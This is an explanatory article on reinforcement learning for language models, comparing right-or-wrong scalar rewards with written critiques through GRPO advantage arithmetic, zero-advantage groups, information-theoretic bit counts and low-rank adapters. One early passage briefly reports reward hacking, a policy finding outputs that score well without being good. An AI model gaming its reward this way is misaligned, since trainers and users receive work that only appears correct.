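# Scalar Rewards and Written Feedback in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

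## What signal does a language model receive in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its attempt is a piece of text, such as a solution to a maths problem or a computer program. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training such models to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, describes a well-known demonstration in which reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model had no prior training on worked solutions in the desired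 style.

Reinforcement learning usually scores a language model's answer with a single number, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two answers that fail for different reasons then both get 0, and several research groups argue that written feedback would preserve information that is lost in the number. Whether they are right depends on how the training procedure uses the number.

### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

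Researchers call the model under training the *policy* and write it π(y | x), the probability that the model produces text y in response to prompt x. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. Sampling is random, so the same policy can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A problem's *pass rate* is the probability that a single rollout solves it. A *verifier* is a program or model that checks a rollout, and a *scalar reward* is a single number that the verifier returns.

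*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation 2x + 5 = 13 as an example. The policy writes out some algebra and ends with an answer. A typical verifier ignores the algebra. It extracts the final answer, compares it with the stored solution, x = 4, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the *DeepSeek-R1* training runs, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find it. A reward that depends only on whether the final result is right is called an *outcome reward*.

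For a coding problem, the verifier runs the program on a set of test cases. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that crashes on one input because line 73 divides by zero. The programming environment prints the type of error, the line number and the input that caused it. Training on the outcome reward alone discards this message and uses only the reward of 0.

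The usual name for this kind of training is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train an open language model after its initial training on general text. Earlier systems mostly took their scores from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced this network with a verification function that returns a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It used this method on about 30,000 prompts, made up of school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with a checkable constraint.

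DeepSeek-AI used rule-based rewards for its reasoning tasks, one for accuracy and another for putting the answer in the required format. It decided against neural reward models because it had observed reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. A rule that compares final answers is harder to exploit, but it gives very little information about each output.

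### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to maximize the expected reward J, the average reward over all the rollouts the policy might produce. One obstacle is that a verifier is a black box. Nobody can differentiate "the answer is 4" with respect to the billions of parameters inside the policy. The policy gradient gets round this in a few steps, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in full. For one prompt, the expected reward is a sum over possible rollouts:

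J = Σ π(y | x) R(y)

Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient of J is the sum of R(y) ∇π(y | x). By the chain rule, ∇π equals π ∇ log π. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over rollouts, and a trainer can estimate an average by sampling. In the form that most current methods use, with the advantage A in place of the raw reward, the result is

∇J = E[ A · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

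The second factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is a list with one number per parameter. It gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make this rollout more probable. It depends on the text of the rollout but not on whether the rollout is correct. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-probability and its gradient are both sums with one term per token.

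The first factor, the *advantage*, is a number that measures how much better the rollout did than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves the policy unchanged. In outcome-reward training, the verifier's assessment of the rollout affects the policy only through this number.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes gradient estimates from a small sample much less noisy. It does not change the gradient on average, provided the baseline does not depend on the rollout in question, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own rollouts is zero. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong rollouts add nothing to the sum, and every right one has the same weight whether the problem is easy or hard. A baseline between 0 and 1 gives the wrong rollouts a negative weight.

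### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization obtain the baseline from a second network, which learns to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts on the same problem with one another. The policy produces a group of G rollouts, the verifier returns rewards r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of rollout i is

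Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token of rollout i receives this same value. The full algorithm also clips the update to limit how much a single step changes the policy, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Neither addition changes the advantage formula.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at solving 2x + 5 = 13. Four are right. Two make a sign error when moving the 5 across, adding it instead of subtracting it, and get 2x = 18. The last two give x = 3 without justification.

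| Attempts | What happens | Final answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Correct working, 2x = 8 | x = 4 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Sign error, 2x = 18 | x = 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Unjustified leap | x = 3 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are 0.5 / 0.5 = +1 and −0.5 / 0.5 = −1. The sign errors and the leaps get the same −1. Every token within a rollout also gets the same advantage. An attempt with the sign error goes on to divide 18 by 2 and correctly gets 9, but those tokens receive −1 along with the faulty ones.

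The eight rollouts still differ in their second factor, since they contain different tokens. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, the first update from a group equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the right rollouts and that of the wrong ones. For the group above, the standard deviation is one half. The policy moves towards the right attempts and away from an average of the wrong ones, in which a sign error and a leap count equally.

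If only one of the eight attempts had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65 and that of each wrong attempt about −0.38, so a rare success gets a large weight. Some variants leave out the division by the standard deviation, including the version of GRPO that Hübotter and colleagues use as their baseline. Without that division, an even split gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Under the full formula, the choice of reward values hardly matters, since a verifier that returns 1 and −1, or 10 and 0, produces the same advantages as one that returns 1 and 0.

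### When all eight attempts fail

Now suppose the problem is harder and all eight attempts are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0, and the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set the advantage to 0. Others add a small positive constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that this also gives every rollout an advantage of 0, because the numerator is 0. The same happens when all eight attempts are right. In either case, the eight attempts form a *zero-advantage group*. Generating them still takes computation, but the reward contributes nothing to the update. At most, the drift penalty still affects the update, in versions that keep it.

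How common are such groups? If the pass rate is p, the chance that G independent attempts all agree is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, the chance of no update is under 1% when the policy solves the problem half the time, and about 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. At a group size of 8, 44% of the problems would give no update, compared with 32% at 16 and 17% at 64. These percentages are for a fixed model and collection, and they count both problems that are too easy and problems that are too hard, so they could be quite different in an actual training run.

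Bay and Yearick also say that no group size would help with 11.2% of the problems, because the model got them right either always (7.2%) or never (4.0%). This is slightly overstated. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% would go unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time, and a large enough group would eventually include a success, though sampling that many attempts might take too much compute to be practical.

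A common remedy is to filter out problems whose attempts are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, does this and keeps sampling until each training batch is full. Adding the filter, the last of five changes to the training recipe, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. The filter keeps useless groups of attempts from diluting a batch, but the policy learns nothing from the discarded problems, including those it cannot yet solve.

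Some evidence suggests that the unsolved problems are a particular concern. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two GRPO variants across training checkpoints and finds a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance. But the direction of cause is unclear, because a weaker model fails more problems completely, which would produce a negative correlation even if the lost updates did no harm.

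### Other forms a signal can take

An outcome reward is the sparsest of several signals a language model can receive. A *step score* is a number given to one step of the reasoning. It usually comes from a *process reward model*, a network trained to give such scores. In the example, a good process reward model would give the line 2x = 18 a low score without penalizing the solution's opening line.

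A *critique* is written feedback on what is wrong with a rollout, such as "you added 5 to the right-hand side and should have subtracted it." Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that such feedback can locate an error, name a constraint that the answer violates or suggest a fix. Critiques are one kind of *rich feedback*, which is any feedback in text, including the division-by-zero message above.

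*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. When the teacher supplies probabilities, the student gets a target for every possible next token at every position, which is a far denser signal than one number per rollout. However, Hübotter and colleagues observe that a teacher worth matching may not be available when the goal is to go beyond existing models.

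One of these signals can be "richer" than another because it carries more information, draws on a source that the policy lacks, or assigns credit more finely across the tokens. A signal can have one of these properties without the others, so richness does not give a single ranking.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory provides a unit, the bit, for the first of these. The *entropy* of a random quantity X is the average uncertainty about its value:

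H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the entropy falls to about 0.88 bits because the result is easier to predict. The entropy is zero for a coin with two heads, since the result is certain.

*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity tells us about another. It is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y:

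I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin behind a screen and Ben reports the result. If Ben is always truthful, his report carries 1 bit of information about the toss. If he misreports it one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report carries about 0.53 bits. If he ignores Ann's coin and reports a toss of his own, the report still has an entropy of 1 bit, but its mutual information with Ann's toss is zero.

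The mutual information between two quantities can never exceed the entropy of either, so a reward with only two possible values carries at most one bit about anything, including the kind of mistake in a rollout. Text can carry much more. But if Ben included his report in a long letter about the weather, the letter might have hundreds of bits of entropy, with at most one bit about the coin. A long critique can likewise have high entropy and still give the policy little information about its error.

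## What is lost when different mistakes receive the same reward?

Zhang and colleagues argue that scalar rewards hold back reinforcement learning because different mistakes can receive the same score. In their example, a verifier gives 0.2 to two faulty steps in solving 2x + 5 = 13. One student writes 2x = 13 + 5 and needs a reminder about signs, while another jumps straight to x = 3 and needs to write out the working and check the result. The score doesn't distinguish these mistakes, but the written comments beside it do, with one about the mishandled 5 and the other about the missing algebra. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of this distinction *representational collapse*.

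Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, using an example from outside mathematics. If one reviewer finds a response "redundant but correct" and another finds a different response compact but full of typos, both comments may become a reward of 0.8. They add that some reward models write an assessment before scoring, which the usual training procedure discards. Hübotter and colleagues call the outcome reward an information bottleneck because it hides the state of the environment, such as the cause of a crash. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) argues more narrowly that in GRPO, a final reward alone makes it hard to rank responses with the same correctness label.

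In the cases Luo and Hübotter describe, the text already exists, but the designer of the training procedure chooses not to use it. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that a single number cannot contain the information in the text.

### The many-to-one argument

In one argument, a solution is a sequence of steps, y = (z₁, …, z_T), and the verifier is a function from solutions to numbers. The space of possible solutions has far more dimensions than the number line, so, according to this argument, the function must be many-to-one: it gives many different solutions the same number. Nobody can therefore work backwards from the number to the error.

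An appendix adds a bound. Let R be the reward and let Z be the guidance that an ideal teacher would give, which the authors identify with the correct logical steps. Then

I(R; Z) ≤ H(R)

For a reward with two possible values, this is the one-bit limit from the previous section.

A longer solution better shows how much information is lost. Suppose the policy writes ten steps and gets the wrong answer. The first error could be in any of the ten steps and of any of eight kinds, such as a sign error, a wrong formula or a misread question. If all 80 combinations are equally likely, identifying the step takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and identifying the kind takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or about 6.3 bits in all.

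The verdict "wrong" supplies none of these 6.3 bits, because it is the same for all 80 combinations. It can carry at most 1 bit, about whether the solution failed. Labeling each step "right" or "wrong" up to the first error supplies the 3.3 bits about where the error is, but nothing about what kind it is. A critique that names both the step and the kind of error supplies all 6.3 bits, while a vaguer one, such as "check your algebra", supplies less.

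The gap is smaller when mistakes are predictable. If half of all errors were sign errors and the other seven kinds shared the rest equally, identifying the kind of error would take only 2.4 bits. Knowing the place and kind of an error also may not be enough to correct it. A sign error in step 4 is easy to correct once someone points it out, but a student who learns that step 4 uses the wrong formula still has to find the right one.

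### Where the information goes

Common verifiers do give different errors the same number, but not because the reward is one-dimensional. A solution or critique is a finite string of tokens, which computers already store as digits. Putting those digits after a decimal point would encode text of any length in one real number. In the ten-step example, even a 16-bit number would do, since it has 65,536 possible values and 80 would be enough.

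Suppose a verifier used the reward to encode the type of mistake, giving 0.37 for a sign error in step 4 and 0.52 for a wrong formula in step 6. GRPO would treat the attempt with the wrong formula as better because its reward is larger. Information about the mistake is therefore lost both because an ordinary verifier grades only how good the attempt is and because the update treats the grade as an amount. Written feedback avoids the second problem only if the training procedure has a language model read it as text.

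The bound in the appendix is the ordinary entropy limit, which sets a maximum on how much information the reward carries. It does not set a minimum on how much a critique carries, or show how many bits a correction needs. Zhang and colleagues present the bound as an application of rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits a description needs if some inaccuracy is acceptable. But that theory requires a distortion measure, a rule for how bad each inaccuracy is, and they do not define one.

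The 1-bit limit applies to a reward of 0 or 1, but the example uses a graded score of 0.2. A verifier that scores in tenths from 0 to 1 has eleven possible values, so its score can convey up to about 3.5 bits. It could have given the sign error 0.2 and the leap 0.3 within that limit. The two scores are equal because they were chosen for illustration.

Different solutions can also receive the same critique. The appendix marks the leap to x = 3 as incorrect because intermediate steps are missing, but it does not state that x = 3 is false. The same criticism would fit a solution that jumped to the correct answer, x = 4. A policy could respond to it by adding several lines of algebra that still end in x = 3. Later in the paper, Zhang and colleagues print a fuller critique of the same leap, which includes the information most useful for correcting the policy, that x = 3 is numerically wrong and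 the intended result is x = 4.

### A stricter version of the claim

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) measure how quickly feedback removes uncertainty about the reward. Their measure, the *transfer eluder dimension*, is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which every attempt is informative. An attempt is informative if two theories of the task both fit the feedback so far but predict different rewards for that attempt.

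They apply it to a hidden solution of L steps with S choices at each step, which works like a combination lock with L dials. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a learner may have to try every combination. If the feedback gives the position of the first wrong dial, the learner can solve the dials one at a time. If it also gives the right setting for that dial, one attempt per dial is enough. The last column applies their formulas to ten steps with eight choices each, ignoring constant factors.

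| Feedback | Order of growth | Ten steps, eight choices |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | S^L | about 1.1 billion |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 80 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The full solution | constant | constant |

The difference is very large, but the figure of 1.1 billion applies to a learner with no prior information about which steps are plausible. A language model already strongly favors some steps over others before reinforcement learning begins, and a policy that solves a problem in half its attempts is not choosing steps at random. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses the same measure to support training on critiques, and it also assumes a reward of 1 for a single answer and 0 for everything else.

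The theory also requires a learner that can interpret the feedback. Random text gives an infinite transfer eluder dimension. A large value does not prove that learning must be slow, because, as Xu and colleagues note, some very easy tasks also have an infinite one. In their experiments, a language model reads the feedback in its prompt while playing games such as Battleship, and its parameters never change. The result makes it plausible that locating or correcting an error can greatly reduce search, but experiments are needed to measure the reduction when training a policy.

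### What the gradient keeps

Two rollouts with equal advantages still produce different updates because their tokens differ. Suppose that after "2x = 13" the policy assigns a probability of 60% to a minus sign, 30% to a plus sign and 10% to all other tokens combined. If a rollout contains the plus sign and has an advantage of −1, the update lowers the plus sign's logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. It raises the minus sign's logit in proportion to 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.1 across the other tokens.

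A rollout that skips straight to x = 3 never reaches this choice between plus and minus, so its −1 applies to the tokens where it skipped ahead. Both errors receive the same reward, but the policy becomes less likely to repeat each one in the context where it occurred. The two updates can still affect each other because all tokens share the same network.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern, with an extra factor equal to the probability of the sampled token because it differentiates the probability and not its logarithm. The paper stresses that the update moves probability towards the alternatives that the policy already rates as likely. In the example, the minus sign gains most because the policy already gave it a high probability. If the policy had given some other wrong symbol a higher probability,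 the same −1 would have favoured that symbol. The reward only discourages the sampled token, so what replaces it depends on what the policy has already learned.

That can be enough for a large improvement. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection. In one version, they updated the policy only on wrong rollouts and gave each a reward of −1, so the training signal did not distinguish between kinds of error. The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems that the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

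| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Right rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |

Training on failures that all received the same reward came within a point of GRPO's single-attempt accuracy and did not reduce the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts. On AIME 2025, the same training raised single-attempt accuracy from 6.1% to 10.0%. But both models in the study belong to the Qwen family, which Zhu and colleagues give as an example of a strong prior. A model with a weaker prior would have less to guide it toward the right step. The experiment also did not test critiques, so it cannot show whether distinguishing between the errors would have helped further.

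Giving every wrong response the same penalty works better for some errors than for others. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) sampled eight responses to each maths question and tracked how GRPO changed the log-probability of the correct ones. This log-probability changed least on questions where the wrong responses were partly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format. Penalising an entire solution that is nearly correct also penalises its correct steps, which correct solutions may share.

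Yet nearly correct answers can be especially useful as examples of what to avoid. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions, without reinforcement learning, and found that plausible wrong answers had more influence than other wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. So models may learn the most from nearly correct answers, which may also be the mistakes for which a single penalty is crudest.

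### Locating an error by comparing rollouts

A group of rollouts can also show roughly where an error is, even if the verifier checks only final answers. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO in effect scores individual steps when rollouts begin with the same tokens. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights every token equally.

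The eight attempts at 2x + 5 = 13 include four right answers, two sign errors and two leaps to a wrong answer. Suppose all eight begin by copying out the equation. Six then write "2x =", which four complete with 8 and two with 18. The other two write "x = 3" straight after the equation.

| Text | Rollouts containing it | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The copied equation | 4 right, 4 wrong | 0 |
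| "2x =" | 4 right, 2 wrong | +0.33 |
| "8" | 4 right | +1 |
| "18" | 2 wrong | −1 |
| "x = 3" | 2 wrong | −1 |

All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, but the copied equation has the same gradient in every rollout, so its positive and negative updates cancel. The opening "2x =" becomes slightly more likely, and the penalty falls on the 18.

The method still gives −1 to the correct division of 18 by 2, because the two faulty rollouts share no text with the correct ones after the 18. The average also depends on what the policy usually does after a step, which may have little to do with whether the step is sound. In an example from Sullivan and Koller, the opening of a group's best rollout has a negative average because two other rollouts began the same way and failed.

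Shared openings are common in practice. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six rollouts, 99.8% of the 6,700 groups had some such overlap. But a group counts even if two rollouts share only a few more words with each other than with the rest, so the figure does not measure how often the overlap extends to the error.

Comparing rollouts is also slow. If an unsound step lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to 40%, it takes roughly 50 rollouts with the step and 50 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. An accurate critique could identify the step after a single rollout.

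How much this slowness matters in principle depends on the task. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies outcomes that are the sum of hidden step rewards. With enough varied data, a learner can estimate the step rewards from the totals, much as a shopper could work out item prices from receipts that show only totals. The paper proves that learning from totals then requires more data than learning from step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a class of tasks in which learning from outcomes alone takes exponentially more attempts. A right-or-wrong verdict on a proof is not obviously a sum of step rewards, so neither result establishes how much the slowness matters for language models.

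### Four meanings of "collapse"

The word "collapse" appears throughout this debate, with at least four meanings.

| What happens | What a researcher would measure |
|---|---|
| Different errors receive the same reward | How often a verifier scores two kinds of error alike |
| All rollouts in a group receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero | The share of zero-advantage groups |
| The policy becomes nearly certain of each next token | Policy entropy |
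| The network's hidden states, its internal numerical representations of text, become alike for different inputs | The similarity of hidden states |

These two problems can occur separately. In the group of eight above, the sign errors and the leaps receive the same reward, but the group still produces an update. In a group of eight correct answers, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them, even though there are no errors to mistake for one another.

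*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) defines policy entropy as the policy's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over its own responses. If the options for the next token after "2x = 13" have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, counting all other tokens as one option, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. If training changed these probabilities to 98%, 1% and 1%, the entropy would fall to about 0.16 bits. Such a fall across many tokens is called *entropy collapse*, and it leaves the policy with few alternatives to try.

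Zhang and colleagues define representational collapse as equal rewards for different errors, but the experiment they cite as evidence of it measures policy entropy. They compare their method, STRIDE, which trains the policy to continue from a critique, with TANGO, an earlier method that turns a verifier's written judgements into step scores. Entropy stayed higher under STRIDE, and they conclude that language feedback prevents "the representational collapse observed in scalar-reward baselines". They do not report how often TANGO's verifier gave different errors the same score, and they do not compare hidden states. They also test STRIDE on problems where every attempt fails, which is relevant to zero-advantage groups.

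Entropy is a poor indicator of whether different mistakes received the same reward. When Zhu and colleagues trained only on incorrect rollouts, every error received the same reward, yet entropy stayed close to that of the original model. Entropy fell quickly when they trained only on correct rollouts, which excluded errors from the update. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) attributes it to an imbalance between updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it.

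The higher entropy under STRIDE could therefore have several causes. For example, STRIDE spends part of its training on new continuations of failed solutions, and these grew much longer as training went on. A direct test of representational collapse would sort wrong steps by kind, count how often each verifier gave different kinds the same score, and check whether the policy learned more slowly where that happened.

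## How much information does a reward carry, and is that too little?

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, a limit that Zhang and colleagues cite as an argument against scalar rewards. One bit seems very little for a rollout that can run to thousands of tokens, yet reinforcement learning often improves language models quickly. To explain this, researchers have counted the bits that rewards supply during training and measured how small a change to the model can produce the gains.

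### Counting the bits in a training run

The best-known estimate of this information is John Schulman's, in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). It compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict each token of a supplied text. Each token is informative to the extent that the model could not predict it, so the total grows with the length of the text, giving O(number of tokens) bits per example. In a policy-gradient method, the reward affects the update only through the advantage, so each rollout provides about the same amount of information however long it is, or O(1) bits.

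One of Schulman's experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each, for a total of about 320,000 rollouts. Each reward carried at most one bit, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek-R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Its 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes.

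These bits are about the reward function, the rule that decides which outputs succeed. Before the verifier runs, a trainer can already compute everything in the update except the advantage. If the advantage can take two values, there are two possible updates, and the verdict selects one of them. Writing G for the update, R for the reward function and A for the advantage, and taking the training history as known,

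I(G; R) ≤ H(A)

Even one bit per rollout can be an overestimate. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about the debate that followed Schulman's article, proves a tighter limit for problems with a single right answer. If the rollouts on a problem end in M different answers, their rewards together carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits about which answer is right. The eight attempts at 2x + 5 = 13 ended in three different answers (4, 9 and 3). Their rewards can show which of the three is right, or that none is. That makes four possibilities, so the rewards carry at most 2 bits. With 32 rollouts the limit is about 5 bits, even if every answer is different, so one pass through Schulman's 10,000 problems supplied at most about 50,000 bits.

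### Low-rank adapters

Schulman used the count to predict how many parameters reinforcement learning needs to train. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, called an adapter. It replaces a matrix W with

W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scale, B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. The *rank* is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has 16.8 million.

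A rank-1 adapter for the whole of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so this adapter could hold about 6 million bits. That is far more than the 320,000 bits in the rewards, so Schulman expected rank 1 to do as well as full fine-tuning, which trains all 8 billion parameters.

In reinforcement learning, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning when each method used its best learning rate. This held on both GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, and the harder MATH collection. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, learning curves were almost identical across ranks. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

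This contrast supports the claim that learning from rewards requires less capacity than learning from supervised text. It does not measure how many bits the policy learned, since any total well below 6 million would have produced the same result.

### How the count depends on the pass rate

A reward supplies a full bit on average only when the policy succeeds half the time. If the pass rate is p, a success has a probability of p and provides −log₂ p bits, while a failure provides −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average is the entropy of the reward:

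H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a trainer shows the policy the right answer, and the policy had given that answer probability p, the policy gains −log₂ p bits.

| Pass rate | Average bits from a reward | Bits from a shown answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but occurs only once in a hundred attempts, so successes contribute 0.066 bits to the average. Failures contribute only 0.014 bits because they are almost certain in advance. The researcher Rishabh Agarwal argued in the debate that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. GRPO partly does this by giving a rare success a larger advantage. As the pass rate approaches 0 or 1, the average information per attempt approaches zero and zero-advantage groups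 become more common.

At pass rates above 50%, the formulas give more bits for a reward than for a shown answer. At 90%, they give 0.47 bits for a reward and 0.15 for a shown answer. These figures don't show that a reward carries more information, because anyone who knows the right answer can also tell whether an attempt was right. The two formulas measure different things: H(p) averages over successes and failures, while −log₂ p covers only the case in which one particular answer turns out to be right.

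A fair comparison between showing the right answer and grading an attempt uses the average information from each. If a policy gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and these are accurate, learning the right answer provides 1.49 bits on average, and learning whether one sampled attempt is right provides 0.91. On average, the right answer never provides less information than the grade, and the two provide the same amount when there are only two possible answers.

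But someone has to find the answer before showing it. With a pass rate of 1%, a trainer who samples solutions from the policy needs about 100 rollouts to get a correct one. Dividing the 6.6 bits by 100 rollouts gives 0.07 bits per rollout, about the same as the reward provides. The trainer avoids this sampling only if the solution comes from elsewhere, such as a human expert or a stronger model.

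*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes a toy experiment in which feedback is the policy's only source of information. The blogger trained models to memorize a random number between 1 and N. Theory predicts that a model shown the number needs a fixed number of episodes, while a model told only whether its guess is right needs a number of episodes proportional to N. The blogger concludes from 60 training runs that the theory holds.

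With N = 1,000, the verdict on the first guess provides only about 0.01 bits on average. Feedback of "too high" or "too low" could provide almost a full bit per guess, because it divides the remaining possibilities much more evenly, and about ten guesses would be enough. A right-or-wrong reward on a very hard problem therefore provides much less information than its one-bit limit.

### The cost of long rollouts

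In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord relates the number of bits to the computation used. When a model learns to predict ordinary text, each token can provide at most about 16 bits, since the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

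For reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, Ord assumed rollouts of at least 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed that a rollout might need a million output tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. These rates are lower than 3 bits per token by factors of about 30,000 and 3 million.

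Ord warns against reading too much into these ratios. They compare upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit allows. Rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Many of the bits in ordinary text are also of little use, such as those that specify the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

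He suggests that, at this low rate, models may still improve greatly on the tasks they are trained on but gain fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. The bit count can't confirm this because it does not measure how learning on one task transfers to another.

### Are a few relevant bits enough?

A short run of reinforcement learning can produce a large gain even though rewards carry so little information. One explanation is that a reward provides information about success, which is exactly what the trainer wants. A page of text provides information about spelling, style and facts, only some of which helps a model solve problems.

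A few bits can also be enough when the model already has most of what it needs. Ten bits can pick one option out of 1,024, so if a pretrained policy can already approach a kind of problem in a thousand different ways, ten well-chosen bits could identify the best one, though they would be too few to teach the model a language. On this view, reinforcement learning works well on strong models because it takes only a few bits to select the right behavior from those the model can already produce.

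In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about noise. Features of a rollout that lead to success are correlated with the reward, so their effect builds up over many rollouts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel. A supervised example has no reward to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, so the model has to imitate all of it, including incidental wording. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) argues more generally that data efficiency depends on what information an agent seeks and what it retains.

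The argument explains well why a bit of reward can be worth more than a bit of ordinary text. But the update is still very noisy, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, and the irrelevant effects cancel out only after many rollouts.

Critiques can be as relevant to the goal as rewards are. For example, "You added 5 and should have subtracted it" is about the goal and also gives information about how to reach it.

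### Is one bit a limit of reinforcement learning?

*sft v rl* summarizes an argument on social media that Schulman's article set off. Ahmad Beirami argued that a right-or-wrong reward for a whole rollout carries at most about one bit of information, however long the rollout is. Susan Zhang replied that this limit comes from the choice of reward, and that with feedback on each token, the information could grow with the rollout's length.

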